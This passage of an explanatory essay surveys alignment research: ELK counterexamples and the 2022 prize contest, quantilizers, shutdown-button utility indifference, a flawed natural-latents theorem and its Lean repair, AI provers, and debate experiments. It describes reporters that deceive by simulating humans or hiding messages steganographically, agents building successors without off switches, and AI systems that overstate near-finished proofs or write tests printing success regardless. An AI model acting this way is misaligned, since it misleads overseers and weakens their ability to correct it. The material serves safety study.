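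The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, while the human simulator only has to store how objects behave. As objects get larger, the patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells, but the description of how the objects behave grows more slowly. At some size the direct translator becomes more complex, and the penalty favours the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues admitted that low-level physics wasn't a realistic example and that the gap couldn't grow forever in a world of finite complexity, but they thought other kinds of mismatch could also make translation complicated.

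The builder penalizes reporters for **computation time**, because the human simulator has to reason through the whole human net to answer even one question, whereas the direct translator seems to need only to look up the answer. The breaker first objects that looking up the answer may also be slow. In a predictor with 10 trillion nodes, almost any question might require looking at very many of them.

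The builder can fairly reply that the predictor has already done its own reasoning, and the direct translator may be able to reuse the results, while the human simulator has to start from scratch. This advantage could last however large the predictor becomes, but only if the training questions are hard enough for the human simulator. An encrypted message would be hard enough, but the predictor couldn't read it either, so both reporters would fail. The builder needs questions that are hard to answer from the video but easy for anyone who knows what happened. Christiano and colleagues had no such dataset, but they couldn't rule one out and left the approach open.

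**Dependence on downstream variables.** The predictor computes the predicted video last. The human simulator needs that video, while the direct translator can use nodes computed earlier. So the builder penalizes the reporter for its own computation and for all the computation that produced the nodes it reads.

Suppose a thief steals the diamond and puts up a fake screen, which rips some time later. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has also predicted whether the screen rips on camera, because people who saw it rip would realise what had happened.

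The breaker changes the order of events so that the thief tampers with the camera first, does it perfectly, and steals the diamond only if nobody can tell. When the tampering happens, the predictor has not yet computed whether there will be a theft, but it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. A bad reporter can search for any argument that the diamond is safe *or* that people will believe it is, and stop as soon as it finds one. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training set, training may produce a reporter that uses it.

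The builder did better by checking whether the reporter's answers were consistent across many videos. In an example by Christiano and colleagues, some action sequences share a feature that looks innocent, such as repeated access to one place in memory. In these sequences, the AI tampers with the camera 49% of the time and really stops the thief 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about half of the cases. People can see the feature but not its purpose, and they expect tampering and a real rescue to happen 1% of the time each.

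The human simulator therefore has to explain a safe-looking diamond in half of the cases, and by human standards tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations. It reports each about 25% of the time, but almost never both. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases (0.25 × 0.25). The direct translator reports both in about 0.5% of cases (0.49 × 0.01), the rate expected for independent events. Developers could look for strange correlations like the human simulator's and penalize them.

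A bad reporter could adjust its answers to hide the correlation. It would first have to find where the human net makes mistakes, and running the full predictor repeatedly to do this could take longer than honest translation. The breaker suggests that the reporter could use a medium-sized model instead. If that model is only twice as large as the human net, and the predictor is a trillion times as large, running the medium-sized model many times still takes comparatively little compute. Christiano and colleagues thought this reply was far from conclusive, and that some check of this kind might still give honesty a large advantage.

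The counterexamples in this part of the chain are less decisive than the earlier ones because they need extra assumptions, each of which a builder can attack. Under quite ordinary conditions, the human simulator defeats the plan to label easy cases. To defeat the regularizers, the breaker has to assume more about the predictor, for instance that it is enormous, or that it works out what people will believe before it works out what is true.

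### The prize contest of 2022

The Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to try in January and February 2022. Its announcement listed nine features of a difficult world, most of them taken from the counterexamples above. A new proposal had to work in a world with all nine features, or explain why some of them were impossible or contradicted each other. This helped keep builders from forgetting older objections when they answered the latest one. Entrants could win a prize without solving the whole problem if they forced the breaker to come up with something new. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* recommended the contest partly because it required only a single "move and counter-move".

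The list also covered some proposals that were not in the original report. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discussed the hope that invisible tampering would resemble visible tampering, perhaps because both exploit the same unknown facts about physics. The contest rules therefore included a world where people can see no similarity between the two kinds of tampering.

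The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800. The Center had offered up to $50,000 for a proposal that was new to the organisers and either very promising or impossible to break without a new idea, but no entry won that much.

#### Answers that are useful to a second AI

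Many entrants based their proposals on the observation that an honest reporter passes on information that isn't in the video. A crude version rewards reporters whose answers vary when the predictor's state changes and the video doesn't. But a human simulator can also get this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the worlds that fit the video. The Alignment Research Center gave the best of these proposals honourable mentions.

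A better version rewards the reporter for *useful* information. The developers train a second AI to do some task using the reporter's answers, most often guessing the predictor's activations (the intermediate values in its computation), and the reporter scores well if its answers help. Random answers shouldn't help much, especially if the second AI has limited computing power.

The first counterexample is steganography, or hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. The reporter can use its phrasing to encode information for the second AI without changing what the answer means. Entrants tried to prevent this by allowing only a few possible answers and checking that the reporter's answers were consistent with each other.

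The breaker then assumes that the reporter can efficiently encode its message in the choice of a whole imaginary world. For example, the reporter can make up what is happening on the far side of the moon, which has no bearing on the vault, and use it as code. The builder can ban questions about irrelevant facts like this. But wherever people think tampering is possible, the video leaves many relevant facts open, including whether there was any tampering, and the reporter can use those as well. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes for proposals that could withstand simple steganography, because the breaker needed a substantive extra assumption to defeat them.

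#### Answers that change gradually

Suppose a thief puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. The first attempt takes a second, the next half a second, and so on, until the tenth is fast enough to fit between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers about them. The human simulator answers that the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts and safe in the tenth. The builder proposes penalizing a reporter when its answers jump like this although the world has changed only a little.

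To apply this penalty, the developers need to measure how much the world has changed, and the obvious way is to compare the predictor's activations. But the predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" would barely change the list but could greatly change what it describes. Honest answers would then change sharply too, and a human simulator's answers could change more smoothly.

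The builder could train the predictor to use a smoother representation, for instance one in which the future depends continuously on the present. But in the real world, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center had not found a definition of continuity that avoided such problems. It listed only one prizewinner for this idea, Sam Marks, who received $20,000 in the first round.

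#### Compressing the predictor's state

The builder can also try to remove the information the human simulator needs. Another model compresses the predictor's state before the reporter receives it, keeping enough to answer a large set of questions but discarding whatever would allow anyone to reconstruct the video. Without the video, the reporter can't easily work out what people would believe after watching it, so answering honestly may be its best strategy.

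The breaker has the compressor do the simulating. The compressor computes the probability people would assign to each possible world after seeing the video, groups together worlds in which the questions have the same answers, and stores the result in the shortest possible code. This code reveals nothing about the video beyond what the answers imply. It is also shorter than a code that supports honest answers, because it leaves out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people.

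This may take too much computation, since the simplest version has to go through every possible world. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that it was unclear whether the counterexample was feasible. It expected the best compressor in practice to do something like honest translation in some places and to imitate people in others. So a builder could revive this proposal by showing that every shortcut takes too much computation.

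### How much the contest added

Most of the submissions explored approaches that the organisers had already considered, and the Alignment Research Center said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The prizewinning proposals also converged. Of the 29 entries on the list of prizewinners, counting each team as one, 16 appear under the idea of making the reporter useful to another AI. Several submissions did contain perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to the organisers, and the quality surprised them.

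The entrants had read the same report, with the same test case and examples of good moves, so it isn't surprising that many of them had similar ideas. This convergence might still mean that the original researchers had already covered most of the promising ideas, but almost 200 proposals produced this way are much weaker evidence of that than the same number from people who had worked on the problem independently.

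The judging was less definite than the rules of the game suggest. The Alignment Research Center admitted that it made many fuzzy judgement calls, applied slightly inconsistent standards in the two halves of the contest, and no doubt made plenty of mistakes it lacked time to correct. The judges had difficulty deciding what counts as a new counterexample. Several entrants proposed to penalize a reporter for reading too many of the predictor's activations. In some versions, a few activations could be enough to reveal what people will believe but not what is true. That objection has the same structure as the one about the thief who tampers first, but it isn't technically the same, and the judges found it unclear whether such proposals deserved a prize. Most of the proposals contained other ingredients that required a more complex counterexample, so the judges didn't have to decide.

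The Alignment Research Center also judged whether its own counterexamples succeeded. If one of them was wrong, a sound idea may have been recorded as a failure, and the contest had no independent check that would have caught the mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) warned readers that many of the objections would seem speculative, nitpicky or bizarre. It described the aim as finding a scheme that could fail only if a great many pessimistic assumptions were true. A prize therefore meant that the Center had needed at least one more such assumption than before to break the scheme. The prize was little evidence of whether the scheme would work on a real model, which was left to later experiments.

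The rounds may have been more reliable as training. One contestant, who later reviewed the report under ARC's announcement of it, wrote that most of its value for them came from seeing the builder and breaker at work. The organisers partly intended this, since they had offered prizes for ideas they already knew in order to support people learning to do this kind of research.

### Progress by the end of 2022

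In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to a solution, or at least understand much better why the problem was difficult. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change their whole picture of the problem.

In an April 2022 update quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Mark Xu said that after about nine months of work, he felt the team had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" but had found nothing like a "core obstruction". He still thought a solution in the worst case was plausible, with maybe a one-in-three chance. His estimate was lower than Christiano's, but the two may have been estimating different things, since a solution could exist without anyone finding it.

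Four months into the period, and two months after the contest closed, the researchers had ruled out easy solutions, which was useful. But they had neither a scheme they couldn't break nor a case that defeated every scheme, and several lines of work were unfinished.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that even a solution would help much. In remarks that Astral Codex Ten also quotes, he argued that an AI might suddenly become far more capable, and that the improvement might not come from gradient descent. The AI could invent concepts that the reporter had never learned to translate. A reporter that kept up would need to be very capable itself, which would raise the question of how to keep the reporter honest. The game assumes that gradient descent produces the knowledge the reporter has to translate, so a scheme could win every round and still be open to Soares's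 objection.

Another reviewer of the Alignment Research Center's announcement, writing after the contest, believed the problem was still open. The center kept working on it and later published a paper on how to formalize the presumption of independence, a question it described as central to its approach at the time.

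## How to turn an argument into a theorem, and what a proof leaves unchecked

Several of the SmartVault rounds ended in a judgement call, such as whether a bad reporter's shortcut would take too much computation. A proof can replace some of these judgements. To attempt one, a researcher defines every object in the argument, states a conclusion precise enough to be true or false, and justifies each step from assumptions written down beforehand.

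Suppose a builder tries to prove that, under the plan to label only easy questions, a reporter that matches every label will also be honest after deployment. If the labels are correct, the reporter is honest on the training questions. To extend this to questions that people can't answer, the builder needs another assumption, such as that any two reporters that agree in training also agree afterwards. It is easy to rely on this assumption in conversation without noticing, but in a proof the builder has to write it down. A breaker who checks it will soon find a counterexample in the direct translator and the human simulator, which can agree in training and differ afterwards.

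When the builder can't prove a step, it helps to keep all the other assumptions and look for a case where that step is false. Such a case is often a counterexample to the whole proposal. An assumption that no step uses is also worth checking, because either the result is more general than the builder thought or the proof has skipped something.

A finished proof can still mislead people. An assumption may be false in the real world, the definitions may not capture what people meant, or a step may be wrong even though careful readers accepted it.

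### An assumption that may be false: quantilizers

An agent that maximizes a score can do terrible damage if the score leaves out something people care about. *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. The post announced a paper by Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, about a less extreme kind of agent called a *quantilizer*.

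A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the trades a human trader might make and how likely each one is. It scores the trades and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the base distribution's probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how likely the human would be to make it.

Let γ(*a*) be the probability that the human makes trade *a*, and let *c*(*a*) be its true cost, which is never negative and which nobody knows how to write down. For any agent that makes trade *a* with probability π(*a*), the expected cost is

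E[cost] = Σ γ(*a*) × [π(*a*) / γ(*a*)] × *c*(*a*).

The ratio in brackets is how many times more likely the agent is than the human to make that trade. If the ratio never exceeds some number *K*, the agent's expected cost is at most *K* times the human's. No such *K* exists for a maximizer, because it always makes the top-scoring trade, however rarely a human would. The proof fails at this step because of trades that score very well but that people almost never make, so a breaker should look for the disaster among those trades.

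For a quantilizer the ratio is at most 1/*q*, since it only rescales the top fraction *q* so that the probabilities add up to 1. Therefore

E[cost of quantilizer] ≤ (1/*q*) × E[cost of base distribution].

Suppose one in a billion human trades crashes the market, at a cost of 1,000, and every other trade costs nothing. The human's expected cost per trade is 0.000001, so if *q* is 0.01, the bound is 0.0001. If the trade that causes the crash also gets the highest score, a maximizer always makes it, at a cost of 1,000. The quantilizer makes it once in 10 million trades, for an expected cost of exactly 0.0001, equal to the bound.

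The derivation is correct, so a critic has to examine its assumptions. One is that costs are never negative. *When to use quantilization* states this as the condition that the part of the reward the developers left out is never positive. In that setting, it reports an argument by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy that quantilizing gives the best guaranteed lower bound on performance. Without the condition, large harms and large benefits can cancel. If half of a human's trades do a million units of unmeasured harm and the other half do a million units of unmeasured good, the base cost is zero. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 might choose only the harmful half, and its expected cost would be a million, although the formula gives zero.

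The bound also depends on the base distribution being safe. *When to use quantilization* gives a reasonable argument for this when the base is a careful person: a teacher may forget to include some failures in the reward, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. In practice, though, the base would probably be a model trained to imitate people. If the imitation made disastrous trades a thousand times as often as a person, the bound in the example would rise from 0.0001 to 0.1. Ruling this out would take a lot of testing. If a failure costs 1, it takes about 3 million independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the base cost is below 0.000001.

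Repeated choices weaken the bound further. Suppose the agent quantilizes each of *T* choices separately, with *q* = 0.01. If the costs add up, and the base cost is 0.000001 each time whatever happened before, the bound on the total is 0.0001 × *T*, which reaches 1 after 10,000 choices. But the harm may come from a combination of choices, such as a series of trades that together crash the market. Each choice can make its part of the series 1/*q* times as likely, so the whole series can become (1/*q*)^*T* times as likely. Three choices can therefore multiply the risk by a million. If a human's expected cost over three trades is 0.000001, the bound is 1.

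The builder can avoid this by quantilizing once over complete plans. The factor then stays at 1/*q* however long the plan is, but the agent gets only one selection from the top 1% of plans, so it improves on the human by much less. The proof in effect quantifies how much performance the builder gives up for safety, which an informal argument about "mild" optimization would not have done. Whether giving up that performance makes the agent any safer depends on facts about the base distribution that nobody can derive on paper.

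### A definition that misses the aim: utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. The threat does not stop a very capable AI from misbehaving, because the AI can first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong's alternative was to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

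Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied this idea using an agent with a shutdown button. They call an AI system *corrigible* if it goes along when its creators try to correct it, although a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. They wanted a utility function, which is a numerical score for outcomes, that would make the agent

- shut down safely if someone presses the button;
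- have no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed;
- have no incentive to cause the button to be pressed;
- pass the same shutdown behaviour on to any subsystem it builds and any new version of itself;
- pursue its normal goal the rest of the time.

The construction uses a normal utility function *U*ₙ and a shutdown utility function *U*ₛ, which rewards shutting down. The agent takes an action *a*, then someone either presses the button or doesn't, and then the agent acts again. If nobody presses, the agent's utility is *U*ₙ. If someone does, it is *U*ₛ plus a compensating payment θ(*a*), where

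θ(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | not pressed, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | pressed, *a*].

If *p* is the probability of a press, the expected utility of action *a* is

(1 − *p*) × E[*U*ₙ | not pressed, *a*] + *p* × (E[*U*ₛ | pressed, *a*] + θ(*a*)) = E[*U*ₙ | not pressed, *a*].

The shutdown terms cancel and *p* disappears, so the agent gains nothing merely by making a press more or less likely. Once someone has pressed the button, *a* is in the past and θ(*a*) is a fixed number, so the agent maximizes *U*ₛ by shutting down. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* emphasizes that the results in this area follow directly from maximizing expected utility and do not rely on esoteric ideas about agents.

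But under the same calculation, the agent fails the requirement about successors. Suppose it can build a successor with a working off switch, which will produce 99 units of normal utility, or one without a switch, which will produce 100. The agent evaluates both as if nobody will ever press the button, so it builds the one without a switch. If someone then presses the button and the successor keeps running, *U*ₛ will be low, but the compensation term θ(*a*) will be higher by exactly the same amount, so the agent loses nothing by building a successor that ignores the button. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a reference article on the idea, includes among its aims that the AI should want to preserve the switch even if it can modify itself, but indifference doesn't give the AI that desire.

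This simple version can also violate the requirement not to cause a press, because the agent can gain by choosing *when* presses occur. Suppose a factory makes 100 widgets, or none if a machine breaks, and the machine breaks half the time. If nobody presses the button in either case, the agent expects 50 widgets. If the agent rigs the button so that a breakdown triggers it, the machine has worked in every case where the button stays unpressed, and the formula gives 100. A builder can fix this by calculating the payment from what would have happened in the same circumstances if the signal had not arrived. But the agent still plans as though the button will never matter, so the fix doesn't solve the problem with successors.

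None of this shows an error in the algebra, because the theorem is only about indifference to a button. The aim was an agent that cooperates with correction, which also requires the agent to keep the button working and to make sure that it receives the right instruction. Soares and colleagues could see the difference because they had written their requirements separately from the construction. They concluded that nobody had yet shown that any of the proposals met all the requirements. A researcher who had started with the formula, and called any agent that satisfied it corrigible, would have had a valid proof but no separate requirements to check it against.

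### An invalid step: the resampling theorem

John Wentworth and David Lorell work on *natural latents*, summaries of data that should stay the same for agents with different ontologies. Their work is relevant to the ontology mismatch that Christiano and colleagues encountered. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a theorem that turned out to be false, and the public record shows fairly precisely how people found the mistake.

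Suppose someone secretly chooses between a coin that usually lands heads and one that usually lands tails, and tosses it 400 times. Let Λ be the choice of coin, *X*₁ the number of heads in the first 200 tosses and *X*₂ the number in the rest. Either count is nearly enough to identify the coin, so once you know one, the other adds almost nothing about Λ. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition redundancy. Now draw a new guess at the coin, Λ′, using only *X*₂. By construction, *X*₁ adds nothing about Λ′ once you know *X*₂. It seems obvious that *X*₂ should also add very little about Λ′ once you know *X*₁.

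Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, claimed to prove this. They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P* ln(*P*/*Q*),

which is zero when the distributions *P* and *Q* are identical and grows as *Q* becomes a worse approximation to *P*. If both redundancy errors for Λ are at most ε, they argued, the remaining error for Λ′ is at most 9ε.

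They first replaced Λ with a variable that equals Λ a small fraction of the time and is otherwise blank. This shrinks every error by the same factor, so if the inequality fails anywhere, it also fails for arbitrarily small errors, and proving it for tiny errors is enough. They then used a standard approximation for tiny errors, in which the KL divergence is about twice the squared Hellinger distance, 2Σ(√*P* − √*Q*)², which turns the problem into ordinary geometry. Three distances of at most √(ε/2) lie end to end, so the total is at most 3√(ε/2), and squaring and doubling this gives 9ε.

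The mistake is combining the shrinking with the approximation. The approximation is good when *P*/*Q* is close to 1 for every outcome, but shrinking *P* and *Q* together doesn't change their ratio. For example, if an event has probability 0.01 under *P* and 0.0001 under *Q*, the ratio is 100, and it is still 100 after both are divided by 100.

| Probability under *P* and *Q* | KL divergence | Twice squared Hellinger distance | Ratio |
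|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.0001 | 0.0362 | 0.0162 | 2.23 |
| 0.0001 and 0.000001 | 0.000362 | 0.000162 | 2.23 |

Both quantities become tiny, but the KL divergence remains more than twice its supposed approximation. The gap would be larger if *Q* were even smaller relative to *P*.

The resampling theorem was public by 22 August 2025, when Wentworth and Lorell relied on it in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. This second theorem, the one they really wanted, concerned whether an approximate natural latent that includes some randomness can always be replaced with one computed directly from the data, with a limited loss of accuracy. They had spent most of four months on it and expected nearly all their later work to build on it. About two months later, around the middle of October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood reported a counterexample to the resampling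 theorem in which the error grew by a factor of more than 10.

According to the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Gillen and Harwood had worked through the proof carefully and felt confident of every step. They ran a numerical search to see how far they could lower the 9, and it returned a case that broke the bound. One of them was "totally convinced it was a numerical error" and spent a full day trying to trace it in the code. They found the faulty step in the proof only after they had switched to software that handles formulas symbolically and the violation was still there.

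Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and had also attributed them to numerical error. Their original post included a numerical search in which the worst factor appeared to be about 8, which seemed to support the theorem. Even after the report, they first thought the problem with the approximation might not be fatal. By the next update they were more convinced of the problem, and the group soon had an example in which the factor goes to infinity, so no larger constant could make the claim true.

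In this case, four people missed the error despite careful reading. A crude numerical test revealed it, but only after both pairs had explained away the test's results. This suggests that anyone who proves an inequality could benefit from searching numerically for violations, which takes little effort, and recomputing any they find with more precision before dismissing them. It also helped that somebody wanted to extend the result, since a similar mistake could last much longer in a theorem that nobody builds on.

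On 31 October Lorell published a repaired version that replaces the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. The square root of this divergence obeys the triangle inequality, so the argument about distances laid end to end works directly. If the original errors are ε₁ and ε₂, the new one is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)². When both original errors equal ε, this bound is 9ε, the same factor as before. But the repaired version is a different theorem because it uses a different measure of error, and Lorell was not sure that measure was the right one for the theory.

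A conclusion can also be true when a step in its proof is false. In November Harwood reported that in the examples he and Gillen had tested, the best summary computed directly from the data scored at most about twice as badly as the best one with randomness allowed. That was good reason to think the larger theorem was true, but the theorem had no valid proof until August 2026, almost a year after it was announced as settled.

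### What a proof assistant checks

The August 2026 proof is written in Lean, a proof assistant. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms of mathematics and earlier steps. Lean could not have accepted a proof of the resampling theorem, because the theorem is false. The proof would have needed a limit on the approximation error, and nobody could have supplied one.

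Lean would accept proofs of the quantilizer bound and the indifference calculation, because both results are correct. Its kernel checks only that a conclusion follows from its premises. People still have to judge the premises and the meaning of the conclusion, including whether a base distribution is safe and whether indifference is what they want from an AI.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves a theorem about debate between AI systems in which both the debaters and the judge have limited computing power. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, from Google DeepMind, has a Lean proof that the main protocol is correct when the argument under debate involves chance. Its documentation lists where the formal result differs from the published one. The formal result does not cover how much memory the protocol needs, and it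 measures time by counting only queries to an oracle, a black box that answers questions. It also changes the definition of how sensitive the computation may be to small errors in the oracle's answers, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

Without such a list, a reader might assume that Lean had checked the whole paper. The theorem is about machines with an oracle, so the developers of a real debate system would still need separate evidence that their judge behaves enough like one.

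People can also formalize the wrong statement. After Lorell's proof appeared, another researcher used GPT-5.6 to extend it from two variables to any number. He examined and approved the formal statement and definitions, then announced the result. He later noticed that the proof, which Lean had correctly verified, covered a weaker kind of natural latent than he had intended. He has since obtained a proof for the intended kind.

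In the same discussion, an AI-assisted review of an improved version found that the advertised constant was 698, but the main theorem that other files would use still had the old constant, 1,771. Both proofs were valid. One participant had also seen AI systems add assumptions to make their task easier, which Lean permits as long as the assumptions appear in the statement.

A reader therefore has to inspect the final statement and every definition it depends on, even if they skip the proof. They should also rebuild the project from a clean copy and have Lean list the axioms used, because a file can introduce extra axioms or leave a gap behind a placeholder. Lorell's theorem got a stronger check. Before the proof appeared, someone else had written his own formal version of the conjecture by hand, and a short piece of connecting code showed that the proof settled that version too. Two people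 working separately could still make the same mistake in formalizing the conjecture, but that is less likely than one person making it alone.

A proof that gives this certainty may explain very little. Lorell declined to give his proof in prose and had not gone over its internals carefully. Its constant of 1,771 is also far from the value of around 2 that numerical tests suggest. Others reduced it to 96, and Lorell expected a proof with a nearly exact constant to reveal much more about the problem's structure.

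### AI systems as provers and breakers

By 2026, AI systems could do much of this work once someone had turned the argument into a mathematical statement. Most of the alignment proposals in the SmartVault contest never reached that stage. Without a general definition of a correct translation, a prover would have had nothing exact to prove or refute.

The natural latents work gives some idea of how quickly the tools improved. In October 2025, while trying to repair their theory, Wentworth and Lorell spent an evening working with a language model and got a short proof of a related inequality, which was a useful lemma. One of them said the result slightly raised his estimate of how much such models helped his work. Less than a year later, Lorell spent about a month experimenting with frontier models and Lean, and got a machine-checked proof of the theorem that both pairs of researchers had failed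 to prove.

The models did not succeed reliably. Another researcher spent around two weeks trying to get Claude Fable to prove the same theorem. The model claimed a similar result, but it found and fixed flaws in its proof dozens of times. He gave up after another week in which it kept saying the Lean version was nearly finished, and he could not tell how much of the argument was valid. An AI system can write fluent but flawed proofs faster than people can read them, so formal checking matters more than it did when people wrote the proofs.

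Using AI to search for counterexamples has its own risks. When Lorell published his repaired resampling theorem in 2025, a commenter asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write code to test it, and did not read the code. The first program tried four examples, then printed that they all verified the theorem, as it would have done whatever the results. A second program searched for violations by gradient descent but raised any probability below 10⁻¹⁰ to that value. One of the strong counterexamples to the original theorem had used probabilities of around 10⁻⁹⁰. The repaired theorem has a proof, so the faulty tests did no harm, but a search like this could easily have failed to show that the original was false.

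A stronger model, Claude Opus 5, did better in 2026. A researcher wanted a cleaner version of Lorell's theorem, in which the summary computed from the data had to account for the connection between the two variables at least as well as the random summary did. Claude refuted this version with a small example, which uses two random bits that usually agree and a summary that reveals the first bit with probability λ and is otherwise blank. This summary accounts for slightly more of the connection than an always-blank one, and its redundancy error is only λ*h*, where *h* is the uncertainty that remains about one bit once the other is known.

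A summary computed directly from the two bits can't be blank at random. If it is always blank, it accounts for slightly too little, and the conjecture rules it out. If it ever reveals anything, its redundancy error is at least *h*. The ratio between the two errors is therefore at least 1/λ, which is 100 when λ is 0.01 and grows without limit as λ shrinks. The person who posted this said the mathematics was above their head. The researcher who had made the conjecture checked the argument, agreed that the conjecture was false, and moved to a weaker version. Claude had also pointed out in its comment that the counterexample disappears if the requirement is loosened by any fixed amount, which showed the researcher which part of the conjecture to change.

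## A case that used both theory and experiment: AI debate

Researchers have studied debate between AI systems through theorems and through experiments with human debaters and language models. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two copies of a model get the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Because one wins and the other loses, developers can train the model by having it debate itself. After training, they can skip the debate and use the model's first answer.

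Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or temperatures, because each debater makes only the strongest reply. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

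### The original theorem

The judge in the 2018 theorem is a polynomial-time algorithm instead of a human, so the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. On its own, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI may offer evidence, the judge can also settle questions in NP, where every "yes" answer has a short proof. Each further statement lets the judge settle harder questions. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

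The proof is short. Theorists already knew that every PSPACE question *q* can be put in the form

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1,

where *H* is a polynomial-time check. In words, Alice has a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another statement, and so on until the check comes out in her favour. If the formula is true, Alice wins with perfect play, and if it is false, Bob does.

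Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are really 6. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, so the count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split that one too.

| Round | Alice's claims | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
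| 1 | 4 primes in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 1 prime in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 1 prime in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 4 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | neither is prime | 15 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up and that 15 is 3 × 5. For a range up to 2¹⁰⁰, which contains about 10³⁰ numbers, the debate would take only 100 rounds.

Bob wins because he can count the primes in each half himself. Doing this for 2¹⁰⁰ numbers might take far more computing power than anyone has, but the theorem puts no limit on what the debaters can compute. It also lets the theorist choose a suitable judge for each problem, whereas real developers have to use human judges. Irving and colleagues pointed out both gaps. They wrote that no practical system could play optimally, and that their hope that nearly optimal play would also be honest was "far from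 a solid argument".

The paper's one formal experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole picture, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only the few pixels they revealed. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the pictures. The debaters chose their moves with a search program that could query the judge 10,000 times per move, so they came fairly close to the theorem's ideal players. The experiment couldn't show what happens when a debater knows that a claim is false but can't work out why.

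### Experiments with people

Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving began testing debate with people at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. *Writeup* describes debates between two people who understood a physics problem, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. Most of the problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

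The researchers tried a set of rules, looked for a way that the dishonest debater could win, and changed the rules to prevent it. This resembles the game of builder and breaker, except that the breaker had to beat a real opponent in front of a judge. Ordinary conversation failed early, even with smart judges who spent about an hour on a debate, because the dishonest debater ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. The researchers therefore made the debaters list their claims and objections, and focused each new round on one disputed claim.

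The dishonest debater then exploited ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air. The first half of the argument works under one meaning and the second half under the other, and the dishonest debater could switch whenever the honest one objected. The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. That copy doesn't know which meaning would now be convenient. Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers approximated this by using teammates or by going back and replaying part of the debate.

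Cross-examination also strengthened the theorem. In theory, debate could now settle every question in NEXP, where the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long. But this result still assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano reported on the next stage in *Debate update* in December 2020. Mark Xu, Chris Painter, Mihnea Maftei, Ronny Fernandez and several contractors took part in many of the debates. Paid online judges had often been inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the researchers accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would be hard for them.

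### A flaw that neither side can find

By then the researchers had found a dishonest strategy that they couldn't prevent. They called the result an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but the argument has many steps and neither knows which one is wrong.

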